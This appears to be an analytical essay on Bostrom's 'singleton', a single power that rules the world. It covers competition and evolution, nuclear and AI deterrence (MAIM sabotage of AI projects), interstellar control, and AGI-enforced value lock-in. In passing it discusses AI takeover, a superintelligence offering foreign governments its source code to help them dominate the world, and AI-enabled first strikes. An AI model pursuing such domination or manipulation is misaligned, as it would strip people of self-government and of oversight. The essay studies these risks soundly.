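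Bostrom describes two ways in which eudaemonic agents could lose out. In one, uploads outsource their mental work to specialist firms, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally personal decisions. Those who still do this work themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and less sentimental competitors gradually replace them. The result might be a rich and highly intelligent society with nobody conscious in it. In the other, the workers remain conscious, but the ones who prosper spend all their time on dull, repetitive labour.

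Bostrom argues that art and play may not survive even as ways of showing off, as a peacock's tail advertises its health. Advanced beings could instead pay auditors to inspect one another directly, much as lenders now rely on bank statements rather than Rolex watches. He thinks we have no strong reason to rule out either scenario, though he doesn't predict that either will happen. If evolution does tend in this direction, he argues, somebody would have to steer it.

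Preventing purely competitive agents from arising wouldn't work. Error-checking could stop random mutations, but agents also change as they learn, enhance themselves and combine with others, and only a completely static society could stop that. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves without limit and give up their leisure if they got the chance.

The alternative is to change the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and how fast it spreads. Laws and institutions already affect this relation. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. He prefers a tax to a ban because under a tax people would still outsource the tasks where outsourcing brought the greatest returns.

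But a power that does this alone pays for it in lost growth. As an illustration, take two powers that start out equally rich. One lets its fitness-maximizers do as they please and grows at 5 per cent a year. The other taxes them to support eudaemonic life and grows at 4 per cent. After *t* years the slower one's share of their combined wealth is

1.04^*t* / (1.04^*t* + 1.05^*t*).

This gives the slower power a share of 50 per cent at the start, about 28 per cent after 100 years and about 0.8 per cent after 500. The slower power keeps growing throughout, and after a century it is roughly 50 times as rich as it was at the start, while its rival is about 130 times as rich as it was. Neither rate is likely to last for 500 years, and the example only shows how a small, lasting difference in growth rates affects relative size.

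The slower power has protected its eudaemonic citizens from competition within its borders, but selection now acts between powers, and the power as a whole is losing to its competitors. If its leaders see the trend, they may drop the tax before rivals overrun them. Bostrom notes that such anticipation could quickly bring about what evolution would otherwise do slowly.

A shrinking share is less obviously a disaster for a power that is still getting richer. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson allows that people may be content to pursue their present values with whatever resources they have, as long as they accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. Bostrom considers the outcome terrible even if the eudaemonic agents survive in undiminished numbers, because others will have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile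 lives. How bad this is depends on how much one cares about lives that could have existed. The slower-growing power has a much more immediate reason to worry if the faster one also attacks it.

A singleton could safely grow at 4 per cent, because no outside rival would be growing at 5. To prevent such rivals, it would have to be able to tax or restrict competitive agents everywhere, leaving them no haven to escape to.

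### Property rights, treaties and strong defence

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that secure property rights could protect eudaemonic agents without a singleton. With such rights, the argument goes, agents who value their way of life could pay for it themselves, and richer neighbours couldn't take it away.

Enforcement may fail, because very powerful competitors could seize property in a coup or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Even perfect enforcement would only protect resources that already had owners, and most of the universe is unowned.

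Values may also drift. Eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their preferences, or pass those preferences on intact to nearly all their offspring. If even a few became pure competitors, an equal number of competitors would have to become eudaemonic to offset them.

Finally, people may free ride. A million people might all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one person's contribution will make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else and the eudaemonic agents disappear.

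These replies are arguments against leaving everything to the market, but they don't rule out treaties. Assadi argues that strong coordination among several powers could also restrain competition. He cites the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage shared resources without a ruler. For example, in the 1970s fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Governments have also cooperated successfully to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi also mentions tools that could help states cooperate in the future, such as deposits that a state would forfeit if it cheated and "treaty bots" that rivals would build together to enforce a deal.

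Treaties would have to be very strong to replace a singleton. A treaty about fish or refrigerants deals with one problem, but an arrangement that could tax competitive agents everywhere, hold great powers to its terms and respond to new dangers would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if nobody called it a government. Assadi also finds the boundary between the two blurred, and says it is unclear whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s.

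Strong defence is a better counterexample. If each power could hold its territory against any attacker, however rich, it could ignore its rivals' growth and live as it liked, with no agency ruling over them all. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had something like this protection until sailors could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution is therefore too strong, since each secure local power could do it within its territory. But defence wouldn't stop a race for unclaimed space, and each power would still have to deal with value drift and free riding inside its borders.

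Assadi combines these possibilities into a lower bound. If competition is certain to shape the future unless there is a world government, strong coordination or strong defence, the probability that it will is at least the probability that all three are missing. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are, the probability that competition will shape the future is at least 12.5 per cent. Assadi leaves out the chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI. Including it would lower the figure.

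### How little could a singleton do?

In the reading group, Diego Caleiro proposed a singleton that would only stop evolutionary pressure. He thought it would need far less power than other singletons and would still protect displays such as art, and possibly happiness and consciousness. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a singleton so limited "would not be very important", and that he wasn't even sure what it would mean.

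He probably thinks it unimportant because, as he argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness as such. Anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has cause to survive and gather resources now. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people can therefore expand as fast as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano argues that we haven't seen this in the past because animals don't plan far ahead and human parents can't reliably pass on their values, but machines might be able to do both.

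In the numerical example, a patient eudaemonic power would drop its tax, grow at 5 per cent like its rival and postpone enjoyment until it was safe. This only helps if the competition eventually ends. Bostrom considers the possibility that eudaemonic agents survive but must suppress their inclinations for ever to keep up. A commenter on Christiano's post doubted whether the first machines with stable values would be efficient enough to compete. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought humanity was more likely than not to handle this, but put the chance below 90 per cent.

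Even if Bostrom is right about evolution, it is hard to see how Caleiro's specialist could do its job with so little power. To change the fitness function everywhere, it would have to be able to overrule the economic policy of every great power and defeat any that resisted. An agency that could do this could also end an arms race or divide up the asteroids, so it would be an ordinary singleton that had chosen not to use most of its power.

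## Testing for uniqueness

An agency that could overrule every great power on Earth might still have an equal elsewhere. Testing for uniqueness means specifying the domain and then looking for any independent power that could reach it.

### Fixing the domain

The domain has to include everyone who could affect the agency, whether or not the agency claims to govern them. Bostrom's condition about space colonies and aliens within reach ensures this. Without it, one could draw the domain as small as one liked, and almost any government would be a singleton. The French government would qualify because it is the highest authority in France.

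One government might rule the Earth while settlers live on Mars. If the settlers depend on spare parts from Earth, the government can probably make them obey by stopping the deliveries. If they make everything they need and can push asteroids onto a collision course with Earth, they are an independent power within reach, and the government is not a singleton. A description that covers only politics on Earth therefore doesn't show whether this future contains a singleton.

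Reach also depends on time. Nothing that aliens a thousand light years away do today could affect us for at least a thousand years, though they may have sent something long ago. A world government might therefore be unique for some centuries but not forever, so it helps to state which period a verdict covers.

Some authors use the word without this condition. Zweibelson's *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) considers what an AI singleton might mean for the military, and warns of a catastrophic war between those who have a working singleton and those trying to develop one. In Bostrom's sense, nobody has a singleton yet if others can fight such a war against it.

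### What counts as a rival

A rival is any independent power that could threaten the agency or thwart its plans, whatever its size.

Imagine a province with a third of the world's people and half of its industry. The world government commands its soldiers, collects its taxes and can dismiss its governor. The province isn't a rival, because it can't successfully act against the government. It would become a rival if its soldiers were ready to follow the governor into secession and the government couldn't stop them, even if the province's legal status stayed the same.

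Suppose a country of five million people has a few nuclear-armed submarines and refuses to pay world taxes or admit inspectors. If its submarines can survive a first strike, the world government can't force it to do either without risking the government's largest cities. The country has no control over anyone else, but it can thwart the government's plans, so the government isn't unique.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build human-level AI as a game, includes a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* the damage if the strike fails, and *I* a fixed cost of attacking. An attacker breaks even when the prize *V* satisfies

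π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If the damage is 1,000 units and the fixed cost is 10, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth making for any prize above about 122 units. At 50 per cent the prize must exceed 1,020 units, and at 10 per cent it must exceed 9,100. The defender's wealth and population aren't in the formula, so they matter only if they affect the damage it could do or the chance that its weapons survive.

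A leader might also be able to win such a war but not want to fight it. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state achieve its aims against any adversary while suffering almost no harm itself. A leader with only a decisive advantage could conquer the country with the submarines but might lose several cities. If the leader would accept that loss when defied, and would still be supreme afterwards, the small country is more like a dangerous criminal than a rival. If the leader would always back down, it can't carry out its plans, and it isn't unique.

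Advanced AI might remove this protection. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralize every opponent and then maintain an unassailable world order. The paper cites Bostrom's singleton in describing this doctrine. The methods it lists include better missile defences and cyberattacks that would prevent an enemy from retaliating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that others worry AI could find submarines and mobile launchers.

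But an attacker has to find nearly all the weapons. Delaney notes that a state can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, and that even a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam the launchers would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. These are good reasons to doubt the methods people have thought of so far, but weaker evidence about methods only a superintelligence would think of. Rendall and colleagues compare speculating about the latter to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

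### Mutual sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that would prevent any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers critics.

A state with the only superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They also have the means to do so. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state that expects sabotage would hesitate before trying to get far ahead.

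MAIM is meant to keep the world multipolar. While it works, each great power can block the others' most ambitious plans, so none of them is unique. It might last only a few years, since Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will use the time to build an inspection system they can all trust.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a credible second strike makes waiting safe in a nuclear standoff, but the AI race has no second strike, and a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation has. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because the saboteur acts before the rival has won. It doesn't matter whether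 the victim can tell who did it.

States would still have to know when to act. The proposal's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line is hard to monitor and comes dangerously late, because a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could move towards the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections states would find it hard to know when to carry it out.

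Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

Another objection is that sabotage may only cause delay. Developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier version of the model, and even the celebrated Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. If a project could bring world domination, the risk of delay may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state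 which gives up its programme loses it just as surely as if rivals had destroyed it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state which carries on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that this would slow the project down and reveal the state's intentions.

A delay may be enough to prevent a singleton. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight, it loses its lead even though its project survives. A world in which two powers keep slowing each other down, as in the exercises, has no singleton, though it may be unpleasant and dangerous.

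In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising but doubt that it could halt AI for good. They warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer similar worries by saying that the danger comes from the race itself and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders could see a violation more easily. This would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

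Whether states would dare to attack is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and either state might take the same risk if it could see that the other's AI was improving explosively.

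Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

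The other 75 per cent doesn't necessarily lead to a singleton, because the world could stay multipolar without MAIM. China might expect its nuclear weapons to protect its power, or it might hold back from attacking because it could copy American models quickly enough to keep up.

### Matched, deterred and hidden rivals

The test gives these results for three situations that are easy to misjudge:

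| Situation | Could another power thwart the strongest? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two matched AI powers | Yes, each could resist or sabotage the other | Multipolar |
| One leader and a deterred rival | Yes, if the rival could still retaliate | Multipolar, unless the leader could disarm the rival at will |
| One apparent ruler and an undetected rival | Yes, if the rival is already strong enough | Not a singleton, whatever the ruler believes |

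A rival that never attacks may be deterred rather than under the leader's control. Two powers can deter each other, and a deterred rival may still be able to block any plan it strongly opposes. The leader is unique only if it could take away that ability, in which case the rival stays independent only because the leader allows it.

An undetected rival is a practical worry with AI because much of the progress takes place inside computers that outsiders can't inspect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the designers of MAIM underestimate how hard it would be to observe a rival's progress. If a government wouldn't see its rivals anyway, seeing none is weak evidence that it has none. A secret laboratory that is still years from a dangerous result is not yet a rival, and it becomes one only if the government fails to find it in time.

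### Distance and delay

The domain can also be so large that the agency may no longer act as one. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so sending a message there and getting an answer would take over eight years. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so the answer to a question sent from one edge of the galaxy to the other would arrive about 200,000 years later.

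Force would usually be slower still. If a colony at distance *d* rebels, the news takes *d*/*c* to reach the centre, where *c* is the speed of light, and a fleet travelling at speed *v* takes another *d*/*v* to arrive. At a tenth of the speed of light, a fleet would reach the nearest star about 46 years after the rebellion began. If the colony's economy grew at 5 per cent a year, it would by then be about nine times as large. The centre could station troops there beforehand, but the troops would have to decide for themselves what counted as a rebellion.

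Parts that can't consult each other might still form one agency if they fixed their goals and rules in advance. Bostrom's proposal in *The Future of Human Evolution* to give all colonists a deep desire to obey the same basic laws relies on this. If the law gives each star to whoever the founders chose, and everyone wants to obey it, colonists don't need a distant court to settle who owns a star.

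Unforeseen problems are harder. If colonies on opposite sides of the galaxy each discover a dangerous new technology, they have to respond long before they can exchange messages. Even if they reason alike, they will have seen different evidence. The founders could have agreed to let each region decide such matters for itself, and the colonies would still form a single agency as long as no region's decision could endanger the rest. An interstellar singleton would therefore have to leave almost every urgent decision to its regions and make only a few slow ones at the highest level.

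The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres expect settlement to fragment humanity instead. Settlers in very different places would grow apart in culture and perhaps in biology, and no central authority could act fast enough to keep the peace between them. This is a strong argument that an empire dependent on orders from the centre would not hold together. It is weaker if the colonists all reliably want to keep the same laws, though nobody knows how to ensure that their descendants would.

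Fragmentation need not produce a multipolar world. If the colonies broke apart, each might be a singleton in its own region, provided they could no longer affect one another. They would be rivals if they could still attack one another, even if the attacks took a long time to arrive.

One colony could attack another just by sending a message. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, who suggests that a superintelligence could send copies of its source code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. A hostile power could send the same offer at the speed of light to dissidents around another star. Colonies that can still receive each other's signals may therefore be rivals even if no fleet could survive the journey between them.

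## Testing for persistence

A power with no rival within reach may still lose its position to a rival that doesn't exist yet. The test for persistence is whether the power could stop such rivals from arising, and for how long.

### Does a singleton have to last for ever?

Bostrom's definition requires the agency to be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, but it doesn't specify a period of time. At the end of the same note, Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". For that, surveillance, mind control and other security technologies would have to let it stop internal challengers from emerging. If permanence were part of the definition, he would have no reason to write "might". A common summary of the concept has the singleton "permanently" preventing threats, which is a stronger claim than his.

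An ability can last for a limited time, so an agency that eventually falls to a threat may still have been a singleton. A swimmer who could cross the English Channel at thirty had that ability, even if she has lost it by seventy. One could object that the word "any" implies permanence, because an agency that could prevent any threat would never fall to one, but the agency could lose that ability before it falls.

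Suppose a world government lasts for fifty years and then falls. Whether it was a singleton depends on why it lasted. If it had inspectors in every laboratory and the means to stop any rival, until careless officials cut the inspectors' budget and somebody raised a secret army, it was a singleton until the cuts. If it never had any inspectors, and nobody happened to raise an army for fifty years, it had no rivals during that time but never met the condition of persistence. A government that could stay in power indefinitely but chose to resign on a set date, as Goertzel's AI Nanny would after at most 200 years, would be a singleton until it resigned.

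A supreme power that ends may therefore still have been a singleton, and a long reign is only evidence of one. Short periods of entrenchment can also turn into longer ones, which the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. For example, the leaders of a world government might use surveillance to stay in power for fifty years, and spend those years developing drugs that let them live for another two hundred. By the end of that time, they might have machines that could enforce their laws without them.

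### How small risks add up

If a power has the same chance *p* of falling each year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The table applies the same formula to some other yearly risks. It doesn't estimate how likely any real government would be to fall.

| Yearly chance of falling | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
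|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | practically nil |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | practically nil |
| 0.0001% | 99.995% | 99.9% | 37% |

A government with a 0.1 per cent risk of collapse each year would seem secure to most people living under it, but it would probably collapse within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

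Separate dangers also add up. A supreme power might end through an attack from outside, a revolt, a bad succession, a change in its values, evolution among its members, or a natural catastrophe. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it in any year, it would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Eliminating five of the six dangers would raise that to 37 per cent, so a singleton that is meant to last needs a remedy for every one.

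### Attack, revolt and natural disaster

No existing outside power could defeat a singleton, so the danger comes from powers that don't exist yet or haven't arrived. On Earth, a singleton could monitor research and keep any dangerous technology for itself. This would be hardest while people were still making discoveries, since any discovery might give a small group a new weapon. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that this source of upheaval would disappear at "technological maturity", when society has discovered essentially everything it could. If that point is centuries away, a singleton would first have to survive centuries of new discoveries.

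An attack from space is harder to prevent but may be easier to resist. MacAskill thinks a star system would more likely than not be easier to defend than to conquer. Attackers would have to move resources across many light years, probably in plain view. Defenders could surround their system with a cloud of dust to hit attackers arriving at close to the speed of light, when even a collision with a single proton is extremely powerful.

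Bostrom's remedies for revolt are surveillance and mind control. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who are willing to obey them, and robots could end that dependence. A ruler who could design the population might not even need surveillance. MacAskill thinks people living under a dictatorship with very advanced AI would probably support it sincerely, because the regime would have designed them to. He contrasts this with *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly hates the regime. The ruler would also have to stop gradual evolution among the subjects from undermining the constitution, and Bostrom proposes using taxes and bans to do this.

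Floods, droughts and disease have often upended governments. MacAskill expects advanced technology to make almost all environmental risks predictable and manageable. A government run by machines could also keep copies of those machines in many places, so no single disaster would destroy them all.

Some of these remedies make other dangers worse. Settling other planets protects a civilization from an asteroid but may create independent colonies that could threaten a singleton. Total surveillance makes revolt from below very difficult, but it gives the people who run it an excellent chance of seizing power.

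### Succession

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian states (he published highlights on Econlib in 2005). Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat, but the communist regimes changed mainly after their leaders died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin's death, and after Mao's, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck, later totalitarians could learn from these failures and prolong their rule indefinitely.

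Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and what these leaders see abroad weakens their faith. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. He concludes that the great dangers are political movement towards world government and any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession.

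Reliable lie detection, which Bostrom lists among the technologies that could help a singleton form, might also help one persist by letting a ruling party screen its candidates for secret doubts. Ordinary surveillance would help less because it protects whoever controls it, and a reformer who inherits the secret police can use them against the hard-liners.

A leader who didn't die would solve the problem more directly. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then live indefinitely and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. He may be overestimating its stability, because the copies might scheme against one another as Stalin schemed against his colleagues.

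Rulers have traditionally passed power to their families. Steve Sailer, commenting on Caplan's post, notes that a formidable founder's children tend to be less formidable, though he thinks human cloning might get around this. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a discussion of the treatise inside Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, considers North Korea. A participant named Alcorn doubts that inheritance reliably produces brutal rulers, since it shrinks the pool of talent so much, and cites Pascal's view that it reduces both competence and strife. The reply is that revolutionary dictatorships are the worst because revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, and that there is little hope until the founding generation dies off. Both points suggest that a hereditary regime may survive its founder but become weaker or milder, in which case it stays in power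 without keeping its original policies.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008) and admits that it involves guesswork. Even if exactly one such government were certain to form, its yearly risk of collapse, if constant, would have to be below about 0.3 per cent for it to have a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 74 years. If regimes lasted that long on average and faced a constant risk of collapse, each would have roughly one chance in 800,000 of lasting a thousand years. Caplan's estimate therefore only makes sense if a world government would be much more durable than past regimes.

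That could well be true, because all the regimes in his sample had foreign rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime could become stable only by dominating a substantial part of the world and then eliminating external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No past totalitarian state has come close. The short lives of the Third Reich and the Soviet Union are therefore weak evidence of how long a regime that met these conditions would last, though they suggest the conditions are hard to meet.

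### Keeping values fixed

Even if power always passes smoothly to the next ruler, what the rulers want may slowly change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, could prevent this. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions are fixed for a very long time and cannot practically be changed. MacAskill summarizes their argument in four steps, using the example of a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely.

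The power first builds an AGI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it, then gives it the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all the robots and AI systems in the army and police might obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building disloyal machines, and consult the AGI when the rules are unclear. Next, the power stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that the AGI survives if one copy is destroyed. Finally, because the working machines will learn and change, the power regularly reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American Constitution.

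Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and that if AGI does the same, new experiences might occasionally change what it values. One reader asked whether most of their argument therefore assumed an AGI whose goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Reloading a stored copy of the original AGI is a good answer to this, since the copy hasn't had the new experiences.

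But the stored copy also lacks the knowledge that came with those experiences. After 10,000 years, it may have to judge disputes about technologies and kinds of beings that its makers never imagined. If its successors explain these to it, their explanations can influence its verdict. The founders may also not have had one settled meaning in mind. Hamilton and Madison disagreed within a few years about whether their Constitution allowed a national bank, so consulting copies of both men would not have settled the question. A single AGI would at least give consistent answers, and those would be enough to keep the regime stable even if the founders would have disliked some of them.

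The first step is also very hard to achieve, because nobody yet knows how to give an AGI exactly the goals they want. If the makers get the goals slightly wrong, the later steps preserve the mistake. An AGI with the wrong goals might still run a very durable singleton, though not the one its makers wanted.

MacAskill adds other ways values could become fixed. If people live forever, the first generation to do so could keep power indefinitely. If they don't, they may still be able to choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems that come after them. People may also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make their hatred of unpopular opinions permanent. If these people remain in power, their early choices could influence everything that follows.

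MacAskill assumes that AGI is at least reasonably likely in our lifetimes and that it will drive explosive technological progress. Critics can object that history has been in constant flux, so predictions of permanence have usually been wrong. MacAskill replies that past flux doesn't guarantee future flux, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a chaotic process can end, but it gives no reason to think that history will settle in the same way. His argument for that is that particular technologies would remove causes of change such as death and the independence of each new generation.

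He writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he isn't very confident these developments will happen. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He therefore thinks events before 2100 may settle a large part, but not most, of how good the future will be.

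MacAskill is more interested in whether values persist than in whether any particular regime does. A singleton can persist while its values change. A democratic world republic could remain supreme for a million years while its citizens changed their minds about everything, and a dictator with unshakeable power might spend centuries reconsidering what to do with it. Values could also persist without a singleton, if two rival countries each locked in their own and remained independent. To show that a singleton persists, it is enough to show that nothing can displace the agency at the top.

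### Copying a law across space

Bostrom's plan for an interstellar singleton relies on colonists who want to obey its laws and pass that desire on. He adds in a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution* that the law could require stricter checks on every copy as technology improved, so that the probability of defection would approach zero.

Even if the chance that any single copy defects approaches zero, that isn't enough to keep the singleton together, because it can still be almost certain that some copy will defect eventually. The calculation behind this claim is an addition to Bostrom's argument and doesn't appear in his footnote.

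Let *p*ₙ be the chance that the *n*th copy defects if none has done so before. The chance that the first *N* copies all stay loyal is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_*N*).

Suppose the first copy has a 1/2 chance of defecting, the second a 1/3 chance, the third a 1/4 chance, and so on toward zero. The chance that all *N* copies stay loyal is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × *N*/(*N* + 1), which equals 1/(*N* + 1). After a million copies, each new copy is almost certain to stay loyal, but the chance that none has defected is about one in a million.

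If the chance of defection instead halves with each copy, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the probability that none ever defects stays above 28 per cent, however many copies there are. The two cases differ because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. As long as no single defection is certain, the probability that no copy ever defects stays above zero exactly when the sum of the chances is finite.

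Lowering the initial chance of defection from one in two, as any sensible founder would, doesn't remove the problem. If the first copy has a 1 per cent chance of defecting and each later copy has half the chance of the one before, the probability that no copy ever defects is about 98 per cent. If the chances instead fall more slowly, as 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the probability that every copy stays loyal drops to 50 per cent after 99 copies and to 1 per cent after 9,801.

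Colonies also multiply, which makes the requirement stricter. If each one founds two more, the number of copies doubles every generation. If each copy's chance of defecting halved every generation, the expected number of defections per generation would stay constant, and the expected total would grow without limit. If the chance fell to a third of its previous value each generation, the expected total would be three times the number expected in the first generation. The checks therefore have to improve faster than the colonies multiply. Bostrom proposes tightening them as technology improves, but that doesn't guarantee they will improve fast enough.

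A government whose risk of falling shrinks over time can still be certain to fall eventually if the risk shrinks too slowly. But if it has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first century and that risk halves every century, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. MacAskill's escape velocity requires the risk to shrink in roughly this way.

A real singleton may need less than this. It would make only a finite number of copies, so their chances of defecting need to add up to a small total, rather than an infinite sum needing to be finite. It might also survive a defection if loyal neighbours could contain the rebels. But the copies might all share a hidden flaw in the original, which comparing them with the original would never reveal. Perfect copying also wouldn't stop minds from changing later as they learn.

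### When a singleton goes bad

The more durable a singleton is, the more it matters whether it is a good one. Bostrom considers the chance of getting a bad one a major risk, because if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. When one state among many goes bad, the others limit the damage, but a singleton has no outside powers to do this. A bad state may lose ground to competitors with better policies, or they may invade it. Its people can emigrate, useful inventions can reach it from elsewhere, and the example of more successful countries can inspire reform or revolution.

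Having a single power doesn't by itself make the average outcome worse. If every government has a 10 per cent chance of being terrible, then on average a tenth of humanity will live under terrible government, whether there is one government or a hundred. With a single government, though, either everyone lives under terrible government or no one does. The case against a singleton depends more on how long it would take to recover from a terrible one.

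Suppose that states stay decent for 100 years on average and, once they go bad, take 50 years to recover with pressure from their neighbours. They will be bad a third of the time. If a singleton also stayed decent for 100 years on average but took 1,000 years to recover, it would be bad about 91 per cent of the time. To do as well as the states, it would have to stay decent for 2,000 years on average.

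Caplan argues similarly against people who turn to world government to prevent other global catastrophes. He thinks they could easily be preparing the way for totalitarianism, a greater threat, and suggests that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction. In the comments on his 2005 post, Herb Kahler argued for a world government with a democratic constitution, planned in advance. Another commenter, James, objected that governments already disregard constitutions readily, and would do so even more if their subjects had nowhere to go. Kahler replied that well-balanced institutions would at least hamper a would-be dictator, who would also have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse for demanding extraordinary powers. He has a point about foreign enemies, but a ruler can invent internal ones, as Stalin did.

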